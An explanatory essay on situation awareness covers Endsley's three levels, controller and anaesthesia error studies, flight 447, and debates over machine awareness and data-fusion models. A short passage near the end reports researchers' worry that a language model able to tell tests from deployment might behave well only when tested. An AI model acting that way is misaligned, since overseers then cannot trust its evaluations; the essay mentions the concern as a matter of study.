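# Situation awareness in autonomous cyber-physical systems: the three-level model, its human-factors origins and the problem of validation

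## Situation awareness in human operators

Situation awareness (SA) is a term from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines and in demanding settings. It means what an operator knows about a changing environment, relative to a goal. Pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists and power-plant operators depend on it. The best-known account, by the American engineer Mica Endsley, divides SA into three levels: perception of what is there, comprehension of what it means and projection of how it will develop. Engineers have since borrowed these levels to describe machines.

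Cyber-physical systems, such as driverless cars, drones, power plants and modern airliners, use software to sense and control physical processes. They act on what their sensors and software register, so errors have physical consequences. People share control of these systems, so what a system registers also affects what they know. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science*, give the example of the loss of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed, the flight computers lost a usable reading, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not understand why, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling. An investigator of that crash has to ask what information the automation had as well as what the pilots knew. Whether "aware" is the right word for a computer is a separate dispute, which makes little sense without first understanding the human concept.

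### From the cockpit to a definition

By most accounts, American fighter pilots used the term "situation awareness" after Korea and Vietnam for the ability to anticipate an opponent's next move slightly sooner than the opponent anticipated theirs. Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues (1994), in *Situation Awareness*, a report for a US Air Force laboratory, confirm that the idea started with aircrews and that the fighter cockpit dominated discussion of it for years. The laboratory had set up its research programme partly because the Air Force's Chief of Staff was worried about the subject.

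The term "situation awareness" rarely appeared in books before 1988, but its use rose steeply from then on, as a plot by Stanton and colleagues shows. Endsley was working at the aircraft maker Northrop at the time, and her first concern there was practical. *Objective Evaluation of Situation Awareness for Dynamic Decision Makers in Teleoperations* describes SAGAT, a measurement technique she had originally developed for fighter cockpits. She defined situation awareness in a 1988 conference paper and set out the theory around that definition in a 1995 article in the journal *Human Factors*. Her theory became the dominant one.

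In her chapter of the Air Force report, Captain Cynthia Dominguez tabulated fifteen definitions of situation awareness (SA) from the literature, some of them very loose (one reads, in full, "the pilot's overall appreciation of his current 'world'"). She found that writers were using the same words for different things. Some meant an ability that a pilot has or lacks, while others meant a state of mind that the same pilot may reach one day and lose the next through fatigue. Writers also confused the activity of finding out what is going on with the knowledge that results. Endsley defines SA as the knowledge a person holds at a given moment and calls the process of acquiring it situation assessment.

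Dominguez also reports that Sarter and Woods doubted any definition could be much use. The relevant information changes from one flight situation to the next, so a definition wide enough to cover every case risks describing human thinking in general. The objection has some merit. Endsley's definition refers to "elements" without saying what they are, so someone has to specify them for each job.

### The three levels

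By Endsley's definition, a person has SA when she perceives the "elements" around her, within some limits of space and time, understands what they mean and can foresee how they will soon change. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, describe these levels for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. At Level 1, perception, the controller takes in the status, attributes and dynamics of the relevant elements. At Level 2, comprehension, the controller combines these separate items and understands their significance for the controller's goals. At Level 3, projection, the controller foresees what the elements will do, at least in the near term.

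Suppose a controller has two airliners on the radar, both at 35,000 feet and flying at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. One is heading east and is 80 miles from the point where their routes cross. The other is heading north and is 84 miles from it. The controller has to keep them at least five miles apart unless their altitudes differ enough.

A controller who has registered the call signs, positions, altitudes, headings and speeds has Level 1 SA. Nothing on that list looks alarming, since the aircraft are still more than 100 miles apart. At Level 2 she sees that these two, out of everything on the screen, belong together: they share an altitude, so no vertical gap protects them, and their routes cross. At Level 3 she knows when and where the trouble will come. After *t* minutes the aircraft have 80 − 8*t* and 84 − 8*t* miles left to the crossing point, and because the routes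 meet at a right angle the distance between them is

√[(80 − 8*t*)² + (84 − 8*t*)²].

The distance between the two aircraft drops below five miles after about 9.9 minutes, when the eastbound aircraft is about a mile short of the crossing and the northbound one about five. It reaches its minimum of 2.8 miles some twenty seconds later. Controllers make this projection without algebra. An experienced one sees from the movement of the tracks that the two aircraft will lose separation in ten minutes, just before the crossing, unless somebody intervenes.

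Endsley and Rodgers point out that a novice may perceive the same data as an expert (Level 1) but fail to understand what the data mean (Level 2).

The boundary between comprehension (Level 2) and projection (Level 3) is not sharp. In an example with three aircraft, Endsley and Rodgers classify the controller's realisation that the aircraft are likely to violate separation rules within a certain time as comprehension. They reserve projection for working out which airspace will be free and where further conflicts may arise. Their list of Level 2 items for controllers even includes the projected time until an aircraft is clear of the airspace. This overlap is a minor problem in a design document but a larger one when researchers count errors by level.

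### What helps and what hinders

Most of the 1995 theory concerns why people reach or fall short of these levels, starting with their goals. A controller cannot give equal attention to forty aircraft, so her current goal determines which ones she watches and how she interprets their movements. A flashing alert or an unexpected turn can also draw her attention and give her a new goal. Endsley thinks good operators alternate between pursuing their goals and reacting to such cues. Alternating lets them anticipate the traffic without missing alerts.

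Expectations also direct attention, sometimes badly. Pilots read instructions back so that the controller can catch mistakes. Endsley and Rodgers cite Monan's 1986 NASA study of communication errors. In 71.5 percent of these errors, the controller acknowledged failing to hear the crew's mistake in the readback. Controllers may plausibly have heard what they expected to hear, though workload could also explain the failures.

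Then there is working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine whatever they are thinking about. A beginner has to assemble the picture there piece by piece, and it overflows quickly. Experts get round the limit with mental models, their lasting knowledge of how a kind of system or situation works. A controller who knows how fast a heavy airliner climbs doesn't have to reason about whether it can gain 2,000 feet in the next four minutes. She recognises the situation as one of a familiar type, and its meaning and likely course come along with the recognition. The danger is that a wrong model delivers a wrong answer just as fast. (The vocabulary was unsettled at first. Controllers speak of "the picture", and Endsley and Rodgers call that picture a mental model too. Later usage keeps "mental model" for the lasting knowledge and "SA" for the grasp of this particular minute.)

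SA also takes time to build, which is why controllers brief their replacements from a checklist at a change of shift. Controllers rightly pay less attention to some aircraft, but Endsley and Rodgers argue that they still need some awareness of these to notice when one becomes urgent.

Other researchers reject parts of this account. Stanton and his colleagues attribute awareness to whole systems of people and devices. Some critics read the three levels as a rigid sequence, but Endsley disputes that reading.

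### Awareness is separate from the decision

Endsley distinguishes SA from the decision that follows it, and the decision from the action. The controller in the example may foresee the conflict perfectly and still make a bad decision. She may be new and not know which procedure applies, or she may know it and gamble that she has time to finish another job first.

A good outcome can also follow poor situation awareness. Suppose the controller never notices the conflict, but five minutes before the crossing one of the pilots asks to climb to smoother air. She approves the request as routine, the aircraft pass with a safe vertical gap, and the record of her shift shows no problem.

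A real case lies between these two. Endsley and Rodgers recount a near-collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011, which Danaher described in 1980. The controller realised that the two jets might conflict, but his awareness lapsed when he became absorbed in secondary tasks. He did not follow the situation or mention it to the controller who relieved him. One of the pilots prevented the collision by swerving at the last minute, and the manoeuvre injured 24 people.

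SA is still relevant to performance. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study by Mogford and Tansley in which trainee controllers with better SA also tended to perform better in a simulator. But a correlation across people does not justify inferring one person's awareness from one outcome. Critics have long complained that accident reports do this by circular reasoning, explaining the operator's error by a loss of SA and then citing the error as proof of that loss. Avoiding the circularity requires establishing what the operator needed to know, and what he did know, independently of the outcome.

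### Listing what an operator needs to know

In Endsley's goal-directed task analysis, the analyst breaks the goals of a job into subgoals and writes down the decisions each subgoal requires, phrased as questions. The analyst then lists the information a person would need to answer each question, from raw data to forecasts.

Endsley and Rodgers did this for American en route controllers. They started from an existing catalogue of controllers' tasks and individually interviewed eight controllers then teaching at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy, for an hour and a half each. They first replayed one or two real incidents to jog the controllers' memories. They then drew up the goal breakdowns and went through them with the same controllers in a second session. Experts tend to generalise and leave things out when they talk about their work, so the researchers also checked the breakdowns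 against seven videotaped simulations of about half an hour each. Finally, all eight controllers reviewed the complete draft.

The resulting hierarchy has safe flight at the top and three branches below it: avoiding conflicts, providing flight services, and handling disturbances such as weather and failed equipment. The two crossing airliners fall under the subgoal "assess aircraft separation". One question under this subgoal is whether vertical separation meets the limits. To answer it, the controller needs to know each aircraft's altitude, assigned altitude and rate of climb or descent, and how accurate the altitude reading is. She uses these to work out the current vertical distance between the aircraft, and then to project that distance along their routes. For lateral separation, the questions are whether one aircraft will cross or overtake the other, and how long until they converge.

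The final list includes only things that change, so it leaves out rules and procedures, which are standing knowledge. It also leaves out factors inside the controller, such as fatigue, but includes how far the controller can trust the data, under Level 2. By design, the list doesn't specify where the information comes from. A controller may get an altitude from the radar, a paper strip or the pilot, and the list is the same in each case.

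This answers Sarter and Woods fairly well, since it gives the general definition specific content for one job. One limit is that the eight instructors had been away from live traffic for eleven months on average. Another is that the list records what controllers would ideally like to know without ranking the items, so readers cannot tell from it which missing item would have mattered on a given afternoon.

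### Counting errors by level

In 1995 Endsley also published a taxonomy that classifies SA errors by the level at which awareness first goes wrong. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues applied it to hospital incidents in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (2016).

| Level | Type of error | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Perception | Data not available | A colleague may never have mentioned, at handover, that an infusion line held concentrated adrenaline |
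| 1 | Data hard to detect or discriminate | Noise on the ward drowned out an emergency beeper |
| 1 | Failure to monitor or observe | Staff moved a patient without a monitor; blood pressure had fallen to 60 |
| 1 | Misperception | Somebody took a blood-volume substitute for saline, which looks similar |
| 1 | Memory loss | The other possible reading of the adrenaline case: the doctor heard about it and forgot |
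| 2 Comprehension | No mental model, or an incomplete one | A surgeon's stapler pinned a suction catheter that the anaesthetist had placed too deep |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | Staff who did not know a type of pump gave an accidental high dose |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | A nurse prepared ketamine at the usual strength, though the order differed |
| 3 Projection | No mental model, or an incomplete one | A doctor saw an old tracheostomy scar and did not foresee a difficult intubation |
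| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | A patient collapsed just after surgeons inserted bone cement |

In 1996 Jones and Endsley published the first well-known count of SA errors, based on 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American aviation staff send voluntary reports. They placed 76.3 percent of the errors at Level 1, 20.3 percent at Level 2 and 3.4 percent at Level 3. These figures suggest that people mostly fail to notice things, and seldom misjudge the future once they have understood the present.

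Schulz and colleagues used reports from the German reporting system for anaesthesia, which is also voluntary, and anonymous. They went through 248 reports in date order to obtain 200 that concerned an individual hospital patient. Two experts read each one separately. They identified the critical action or omission, decided whether faulty SA lay behind it and, if so, assigned the error to a level. They found an SA error in 163 of the 200 cases (81.5 percent). Errors of perception made up 38.0 percent of all cases, comprehension 31.5 percent and projection 12.0 percent.

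Those last three figures are shares of all 200 cases, including the 37 with no SA error, whereas the aviation figures that Schulz and colleagues compare them with add up to 100 percent. As shares of the 163 errors, the hospital figures are about 47, 39 and 15 percent. Perception errors are still the most common, but by a much smaller margin than in aviation. Schulz and colleagues suggest that training and staffing vary more in hospitals than in airlines. They also point out that a pilot always has an altimeter, while an anaesthetist has to look for information and decide whether an extra source, such as a line into an artery, justifies the intervention.

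These explanations may be right, but the error counts are not very reliable. The two experts agreed on whether there was an SA error in 90 percent of cases, but agreed on its level in only 66.9 percent, with a kappa of 0.48 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). They settled the rest by re-reading and discussion. The missing arterial line shows why the level is hard to assign. If the doctor lacked a blood-pressure reading, that is a perception error, but if he lacked it because he had judged the line unnecessary, the error was in comprehension or projection.

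When one error led to another, the experts recorded only the one at the lowest level. For example, if nobody attached an oxygen sensor and so nobody realised that the patient was short of oxygen, they recorded only a perception error. This rule is sensible for finding root causes, but it leaves out errors at the higher levels. A small share of projection errors is therefore weak evidence that people are good at projecting.

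Endsley and Rodgers report a contrasting result from another aviation study, Rodgers and Nye's 1993 study of operational errors in air traffic control. Misidentified information on the radar display, a Level 1 problem, figured in 14 percent of the errors, and "inappropriate use of displayed data", which Endsley and Rodgers assign to Levels 2 and 3, figured in 47 percent. Communication errors figured in 36 percent, overlapping with the other categories, and many of them would presumably count as perception errors. Even so, the controllers had often seen the data and misused it. How errors divide among the levels seems to depend a good deal on the job and on who defines the categories.

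Another weakness of both incident studies is that they classified events afterwards, when the coder knew the outcome and could easily see what the person should have noticed. The coders classified the bone-cement case as a failure of projection, although the published account says that everything went well until the cement went in and mentions no warning sign that the team overlooked. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge the danger of hindsight. They also acknowledge that reports are short, that staff delete details to protect anonymity, and that doctors are less likely to report severe complications that could end in court. Neither study coded a comparison set of uneventful flights or operations. Anaesthetists may overlook a small-print label or assume a standard dose on many days when nothing goes wrong, and without knowing how often they do, nobody can say how much such lapses raise the risk.

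## Whether a machine can be aware of a situation

The hospital and aviation studies traced every SA error to a person, because Endsley places SA in the operator's head. In her view, an autopilot can help or mislead a pilot, but any awareness is the pilot's. Other researchers place SA elsewhere, and whether a machine can have it depends largely on where they place it.

### Minds, cycles and systems

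Endsley treats SA as knowledge, which requires a knower. A pilot who reads an altimeter and understands what the reading means for the descent has SA, but the altimeter does not. Much the same is true of teams, where each member needs the awareness their own job requires, and members whose jobs overlap need the same awareness of the overlapping part. Because the operator holds this knowledge, a researcher can test SA by questioning the operator and comparing the answers with the ground truth, the actual state of the world. Stanton and colleagues accept that this approach works for scripted tasks such as a pre-flight checklist, but doubt that it works where several courses of action would do equally well, because then there is no single expert standard to score anyone against.

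Smith and Hancock proposed in 1995 that SA arises in a cycle between a person and her surroundings, building on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of perception. A person's schemas, the mental templates left by experience, direct where she looks and what she does. Her actions reveal or change something in the world, and the result either confirms the schema or makes her revise it. For example, a driver at a junction with a blocked view edges forward because she expects traffic from the left. She sees more as the car moves, and an approaching driver slows down on seeing her bonnet, so she has partly created the situation she is now aware of.

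Endsley's model also contains a feedback loop, so the contrast is less stark than it sounds. In her model, though, the loop produces SA, whereas Smith and Hancock locate SA in the interaction itself. Their account partly fits machines, since a robot that moves its camera to see round an obstacle goes through the same kind of cycle. But they also define SA as a form of "externally directed consciousness", which would exclude any machine that isn't conscious.

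The theory of distributed SA treats devices and people alike. In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, the 2006 paper that founded the theory, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues describe a firefighter who carries a handheld gas analyser into a building. The device senses the level of toxic gas, compares it with a threshold and indicates that longer exposure could be dangerous. The firefighter reads the meter, concludes that he is at risk and heads for the exit. His commander sees him pause in the doorway, realises that something is wrong and orders the crew back to their vehicles. Nobody speaks before that order, and none of the three has complete information about the situation. Stanton and colleagues conclude that SA belongs to the system as a whole, as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which people or devices may hold.

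The founding paper makes only a weak claim about the analyser, that it has SA at least in the sense of holding information relevant to the context. Stanton and colleagues also offer a different reading, in which the analyser only perceives, the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects.

A stronger example comes from Edwin Hutchins's study of an airliner's cockpit, which Stanton and colleagues retell. On the approach, the crew slow from 245 knots to 227, 177, 152 and finally 128, adjusting the flaps and slats on the wings as they do so. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots can't memorise them. Instead, they look them up beforehand and mark them around the airspeed dial with small movable pointers called speed bugs. If a researcher blanked the dial and asked for the speeds, the pilots would probably fail, though they could name the flap settings. It would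 be odd to conclude from this that they had poor SA. On the distributed view, the cockpit as a whole has the information it needs, because the pilots remember the sequence of settings and can read the speeds from the bugs, as long as one of them looks at the dial at the right moment.

### Endsley's reply

In 2015 Endsley argued that her critics' objections rested on misunderstandings of her model. She accepts that operators leave themselves reminders such as speed bugs, but regards these as aids to SA, not part of it. In her view, saying that a display has SA confuses the source of awareness with awareness itself: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else." She also objects that if SA is a property of the whole system, then a system apparently has enough of it whenever the necessary knowledge is somewhere inside, even if the person who needs that knowledge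 does not have it.

That last point is partly unfair. Distributed SA requires the right information to reach the right agent at the right time, through exchanges that its proponents call transactions. In *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), Salmon, Walker and Stanton imagine a doctor in court after a patient has died from a combination of drugs. The same combination had caused the patient trouble eighteen years earlier, in another state. The system held this information somewhere, but it never reached the doctor, and Salmon and his colleagues count that as a failure of the system. But calling it a failure means saying that the doctor needed to know and didn't, which is a claim about one person's knowledge at one moment. Even on the distributed view, identifying a failed transaction seems to require something like Endsley's SA.

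Her remark about inanimate objects allows an exception. She accepts that SA could be in an artefact if the artefact were itself a "cognizant and independent decision maker". The speed bug and the gas analyser clearly fail this test. A driverless car is harder to rule out, because it selects its own manoeuvres and brakes without anyone reading its output first. The meaning of "cognizant" is disputed. A machine might qualify if the word means having and using the relevant knowledge, but if it means conscious, the condition excludes machines until somebody shows that one is conscious.

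### What the aircraft registered on flight 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed off Brazil in June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. When ice blocked its airspeed probes, the pitot tubes, the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the electronic flight control system then responded as designed by rejecting the air data, disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle, and reverting to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. One of the pilots soon said that they had lost the speeds.

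The fault was brief. According to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right display for at most 61. But the pilot flying had raised the nose, and within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots did not recognise the stall.

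Jean-Paul Troadec, who directed the French investigation authority, explained the crash in terms of the individual pilots' awareness. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he told an audience that ice started it but that it resulted "above all" from "the crew losing situation awareness". This explanation has considerable merit, because the crew noticed that the speeds were missing but failed to understand what the aircraft was doing, which in Endsley's terms is a failure of comprehension.

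Stanton and colleagues use the perceptual cycle to suggest that noise, buffeting and the displays may have triggered the pilot's schema for flying too fast, so he climbed to slow down. If so, his action caused the stall, and the same schema made it hard to recognise. They also give a distributed account, in which the system as a whole lost SA. On this account, the trouble began between two devices, when the frozen tubes sent false data to the cockpit, and spread when the autopilot handed over control without making clear why.

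These accounts are mostly compatible, but only the distributed one describes the aircraft's own systems as "unaware" of the airspeed. That description usefully directs an investigator to a point where information went missing before any pilot had made a mistake. It also raises questions that the phrase "pilot error" tends to obscure, such as what information the flight computers needed, why three separate probes failed together, and what the crew learned from the machine about the reason for the disconnection.

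The word "unaware" can describe very different conditions in a machine. A computer may have no airspeed reading, use a wrong one, or have detected that its readings are unreliable. The flight control system had rejected the data, which is much better for a machine than relying on a false value. Part of the aircraft had also detected the stall and was sounding a warning while the crew remained unaware of it. It is therefore misleading to say that the aircraft was unaware, and nearly as misleading to say that the system was, because one part of the system had the crucial fact and another part needed it. A useful statement specifies which component lacked which information, and when.

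Calling the aircraft "unaware" also suggests that it should have paid more attention. Its systems did what their designers had specified, so questions about that behaviour should go to the people who designed and approved it.

### The functional argument

Engineers often credit machines with SA without much argument. Kridalukmana, Lu and Naderpour (2020), in *A Supportive Situation Awareness Model for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Collaborative Driving*, treat a driver-assistance system as the driver's teammate, with "artificial situation awareness" of its own. They infer that it has some degree of SA from the fact that the car can drive for stretches without the driver's involvement. This is too quick, since a car can follow painted lines while registering very little else. A better argument runs as follows:

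1. What makes a state SA is the job it does. It registers the relevant elements, relates them to a goal and anticipates their course, so that whoever or whatever has it can choose an action.
2. A machine can have states that do this job.
3. So a machine can have SA.

Endsley's definition fits the claim that SA is a matter of function, because it lists perception, comprehension and projection and doesn't mention inner experience. Smith and Hancock's definition doesn't fit, and neither does that of Bedny and Meister (1999), who describe SA as a person's conscious reflection on the situation. Anyone who adopts Bedny and Meister's wording will reject the claim. However, researchers assess SA by what operators can report and do, not by what the knowledge feels like, so most of the research still holds if SA is defined by function.

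Assessing a machine's situation awareness has to include what goes on inside the machine as well as the outcome. A driverless car that gets through a junction unharmed may have been lucky, like an air traffic controller who approved a climb without noticing a conflict with another aircraft.

A more serious worry is that the functional standard is too easy to meet. The gas analyser senses something, compares it with a threshold and gives a warning about the future. If that is enough, smoke alarms have SA and the term is no longer useful. One response is to accept this and speak of degrees of awareness, and engineers have drawn up graded schemes for the purpose. But the case for saying the analyser has SA also looks weaker when we consider that the device only compares two numbers, and that the people who chose the threshold worked out what prolonged exposure would do to a human body.

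Perception and simple projection are the easy parts of situation awareness for a machine. A short program can predict more precisely than a controller when two airliners will pass too close to each other. Stanton and colleagues report that automated vehicles likewise measure distance and closing speed far more accurately than drivers do, but that drivers understand much more about what other drivers want and may do next.

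Comprehension is the main difficulty, because it is relative to a goal, and it isn't obvious that a machine has goals in the required sense. A child in the road matters to the child, to the passengers and to the engineers who programmed the car to avoid collisions, but not to the car. A sceptic can say that the car manipulates a representation that has meaning only for those people.

The fact that people set a machine's goals is weak evidence that it can't be aware of a situation, because human operators also work towards goals set by others. An air traffic controller didn't invent the rule that aircraft must stay five miles apart. She might be bored with her job and indifferent to the airline, and she would still understand that two tracks conflict. Endsley's task analysis accordingly lists the goals of the job and leaves out what the operator personally cares about. Comprehension in Endsley's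 sense seems to require a goal that governs how information is used, whoever set it.

Kridalukmana and colleagues argue that in driver assistance, the machine's goals are a subset of the driver's. The systems they describe need the driver's permission to change lanes, so they cannot overtake without it. Because the machine has fewer goals than the driver, it needs less information. Where their goals overlap, driver and machine need the same facts but may get them differently. For example, both estimate the distance to the car ahead, the driver by eye and the machine by sensor.

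Stanton, Stewart and their co-authors also ascribe to the gas analyser the goal of detecting toxic gas, but nothing in the device makes use of that goal. The analyser would work the same way for someone who wanted to find the gas as for someone who wanted to avoid it. A car following a route does use its goal. If the passenger changes the destination, a side road that was irrelevant becomes the next turn, and the car begins to check whether the way into it is clear. This suggests a practical way to test machine comprehension, by changing the goal and checking whether the machine treats different things as relevant.

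A machine that gets its goals from people is limited in what it can comprehend. A human driver who sees a man waving frantically at the roadside can decide that getting to work on time no longer matters. A car whose goals are fixed in advance can work out how the man affects its route, and perhaps that he might step into the road, but not that the trip no longer matters. This limit isn't a good reason to deny that the machine comprehends anything.

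The argument therefore holds for machine SA, the functional counterpart of the human state, provided that the machine's goals govern how it uses its information. It doesn't establish that any particular car or drone has much machine SA.

### A label or a cause

Some critics object to the concept itself, for both people and machines. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, Flach (1995) accepted SA as the name of a phenomenon that needs explaining, because using it this way encourages research into how a machine's design affects performance. He warned against using SA as the explanation, because researchers who treat it as a thing inside the operator can end up presenting it as the cause of itself. He called this "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer".

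Twenty years later, Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, complained that the field had ignored the warning. One of his examples is a study that purported to show that loss of SA causes more incidents when the captain is flying than when the first officer is. He also described how explanations can be circular, as when an operator is said to have lost awareness because he was complacent, and the evidence of his complacency is that he lost awareness.

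Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) had already made the general criticism in *Human factors and folk models*, with complacency as their main example. They argued that concepts like complacency replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. They also argued that these concepts are hard to falsify and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They recommended that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance.

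Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that SA has a large body of experimental evidence behind it. They argued that researchers can measure it through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings, that they can model it computationally, and that it is distinct from performance. The last claim matters most here, because if SA were merely another name for doing well, it couldn't explain why anyone did well. Wickens (2015) likewise stresses the distinction, which Endsley also draws, between awareness and the choice that follows it.

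This is a good answer for experiments, where a researcher can measure awareness before the outcome is known. It helps much less after an accident, when the outcome is often the only evidence of what the operator knew.

Salmon and colleagues think they can escape the circle by attributing the loss of SA to the system, but their explanation is no better. In their version of Dekker's exchange, the system lost SA because SA is an emergent property, and we know it is emergent because nobody can reduce it to individual cognition. Calling SA emergent identifies the kind of property it is but doesn't explain why a system lost it on a particular day.

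Salmon and colleagues' casework is far more convincing. In 2007, a truck and a passenger train collided at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, killing 11 passengers. The official investigators found no causal role for the crossing or its warning devices and concluded that the truck driver had failed to respond in time "for reasons not determined". Prosecutors charged him, but a jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues reexamined the investigation report and identified several reasons. Information about earlier near misses had not spread through the system. The risk assessment tool had not raised enough concern to prompt an early upgrade, and money was short. Features of the site hid the approaching train, and the driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. These details at least begin to explain the collision, and they would do so without the concept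 of SA.

The same lesson applies to machines. Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian and the manufacturer reports that the car "lost awareness" of her. This only redescribes the accident, and "lost" may be wrong, because the car may never have registered her. An explanation would say, for example, that a parked van hid her for two seconds, that the tracking software deleted her from its records after one, and that the planner treated the space as empty. An engineer can test each of these claims by replaying the recorded data, and can change the deletion rule to see whether the car then brakes.

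Investigators can read the intermediate results that a modular system passes between its separate components for perception, prediction and planning, whereas they can't replay a pilot's thinking. This makes Dekker and Hollnagel's demand for measurable specifics fairly easy to meet. It is harder to meet with an end-to-end system, which a developer trains as one network from sensor input to action. Investigators can read few intermediate results from such a network, so they are again tempted to say "it wasn't aware of her", much as they are with people, whose thinking is also hard to inspect.

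The term "situation awareness" can still be useful for classifying failures. If a car's awareness failed, information it needed for its goal was missing or wrong, whereas worn brakes or a bad plan would be a different kind of failure. An investigator can use this distinction to decide which part of the car to examine first.

### Neighbouring notions

Machine SA is distinct from consciousness, though the two are easily confused. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, use "awareness" for a system's functional capacity to represent and reason about its own states, its abilities and its surroundings. Consciousness involves subjective experience, and they think no convincing test for it in machines exists yet. A car's success in tracking cyclists is therefore no evidence that it feels anything, and whether it has SA doesn't depend on such evidence. Even people can keep track of a situation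 with little conscious attention, as drivers sometimes do for miles on a familiar road.

Self-awareness differs from SA in that its object is the agent itself, including its identity, knowledge and limits. The two overlap somewhat, because a car has to track its own speed and whether its camera is dirty, and these are also elements of the situation. Li and colleagues set a higher bar for reflective self-monitoring. They describe an autonomous vehicle with a subsystem that supervises its operation and reports errors, and call this passive because the subsystem cannot change what the vehicle does based on its own evaluation. The flight control system on flight 447 did slightly more than report, since it discarded the data and gave up control, but it did so by a fixed rule, without anything like a concept of itself.

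In computing, "context awareness" usually means that a program adapts its service to facts such as place, time or the user's activity. This is more modest than SA because it does not require a forecast of what anyone will do next. A car that switches on its headlights at dusk is context-aware in this sense, but it needs SA to slow down because a cyclist is about to swerve round a parked van.

The most confusing use of "situational awareness" comes from AI safety research, where it often means a language model's knowledge of what it is and of its own circumstances, especially whether it is being tested or has been deployed. Researchers worry that a model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests. This has little to do with machine SA. A driverless car could handle a junction well without representing itself as a car on a test track, and a language model with no sensors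 might recognise a test from its wording. AI researchers don't all use the term this way. Li and colleagues use it for a system's accurate understanding of its external environment and of what will happen there, which is close to Endsley's meaning, and they classify a model's knowledge of its own identity as self-awareness.

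## How the three-level model was carried over to machines

Some engineers copied Endsley's levels for machines, some borrowed only the layout, and some built their own schemes, which also happened to have numbered levels. The earliest scheme that engineers compared with hers is older than her definition of situation awareness.

### Sensor data and the JDL model

A group under the US Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a defence research body, proposed a model of data fusion, the combining of data from one or more sources to estimate or predict the state of things. Park and Laskey (2018), in *Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness*, date the first version to 1985, three years before Endsley's conference paper. They give a later wording of the levels, summarised here with the two crossing airliners as the example.

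| JDL level | What the system estimates | The two airliners | Nearest level in Endsley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Signal assessment | Patterns in the raw sensor data | Which radar returns come from aircraft and which from rain | None |
| 1 Entity assessment | The attributes of individual objects | Two airliners, each at 35,000 feet and 480 knots | Perception |
| 2 Situation assessment | Relations among objects, and what these imply for them | The two share an altitude and their routes cross | Comprehension |
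| 3 Impact assessment | Costs and benefits, including those of alternative courses of action | They will lose separation in ten minutes; turning one would cost a short delay | Projection |
| 4 Process assessment | The system's own performance against what it should achieve | Whether the tracks are accurate enough to support that forecast | None |

Park and Laskey credit Lambert with noting, in 2001, that JDL levels 1 to 3 resemble Endsley's three. The match is good at Level 1 but worse at the higher levels. Endsley's Level 2, comprehension, is relative to a goal, whereas JDL Level 2 concerns relations among objects, and the mission enters only at Level 3. Prediction also isn't confined to one JDL level, since Park and Laskey describe Level 2 methods that forecast a future situation from current and past ones. A fusion engineer could therefore predict a loss of separation at Level 2 and work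 out why it matters at Level 3, which is roughly the reverse of Endsley's order.

JDL Level 3 also covers more than projection. Steinberg writes in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that it was originally called threat assessment and that it includes courses of action, whereas Endsley excludes the choice of action from SA.

The mismatch arises because the JDL levels classify kinds of processing, whereas Endsley's classify what somebody knows. In her vocabulary, the whole JDL model describes situation assessment, a term the JDL group reserved for Level 2. Engineers had good reason to want a model of processing because, as Park and Laskey point out, Endsley's model doesn't specify how to implement any of its levels. But the original JDL levels left out the person who reads the result. Steinberg and Bowman's *Revisions to the JDL Data Fusion Model* lists "user refinement" among the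 model's extensions, as a possible Level 5.

### Wardziński's safety proposal

Sorting a vehicle's processing into levels does not help show that the vehicle is safe. In 2006 Wardziński proposed making situation awareness part of the argument that a vehicle is safe.

Engineers traditionally argue that a machine is safe by listing its hazards in advance and showing that the design deals with each one. This works tolerably for a robot arm behind a fence, but an autonomous vehicle in an open environment meets combinations of road, weather and other people's behaviour that nobody listed. To address this, Wardziński proposed dynamic situation assessment, in which the vehicle keeps reassessing its situation as it drives and plans its actions accordingly. This requires reliable SA and a prediction of what other vehicles and objects will do.

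The vehicle also has to allow for the quality of its own information. Wardziński named three things to consider: how certain the information is, how complete it is, and how far the vehicle can trust its sources and the other vehicles around it. Suppose a lorry ahead transmits that the road beyond it is clear. A vehicle that accepts this message records the road as clear, just as it would if its own sensors had checked, but on much weaker evidence. If it also records where the information came from, it can hang back until its own sensors confirm it. Trust in the data was already one item on Endsley and Rodgers's list for controllers, but Wardziński made it central.

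He worked out the approach for a simple simulated vehicle and discussed the difficulty of justifying its safety. This is hard because the safety argument now depends on the vehicle's software assessing each situation correctly as it arises. Although the designers no longer have to foresee every hazard, they have to show that the vehicle will recognise those they did not foresee.

### What the machine should tell its operator

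The US Army Research Laboratory used the three levels to design displays. In this use SA still belongs to a person, as it does in Endsley's model, so it does not matter whether a machine can be aware.

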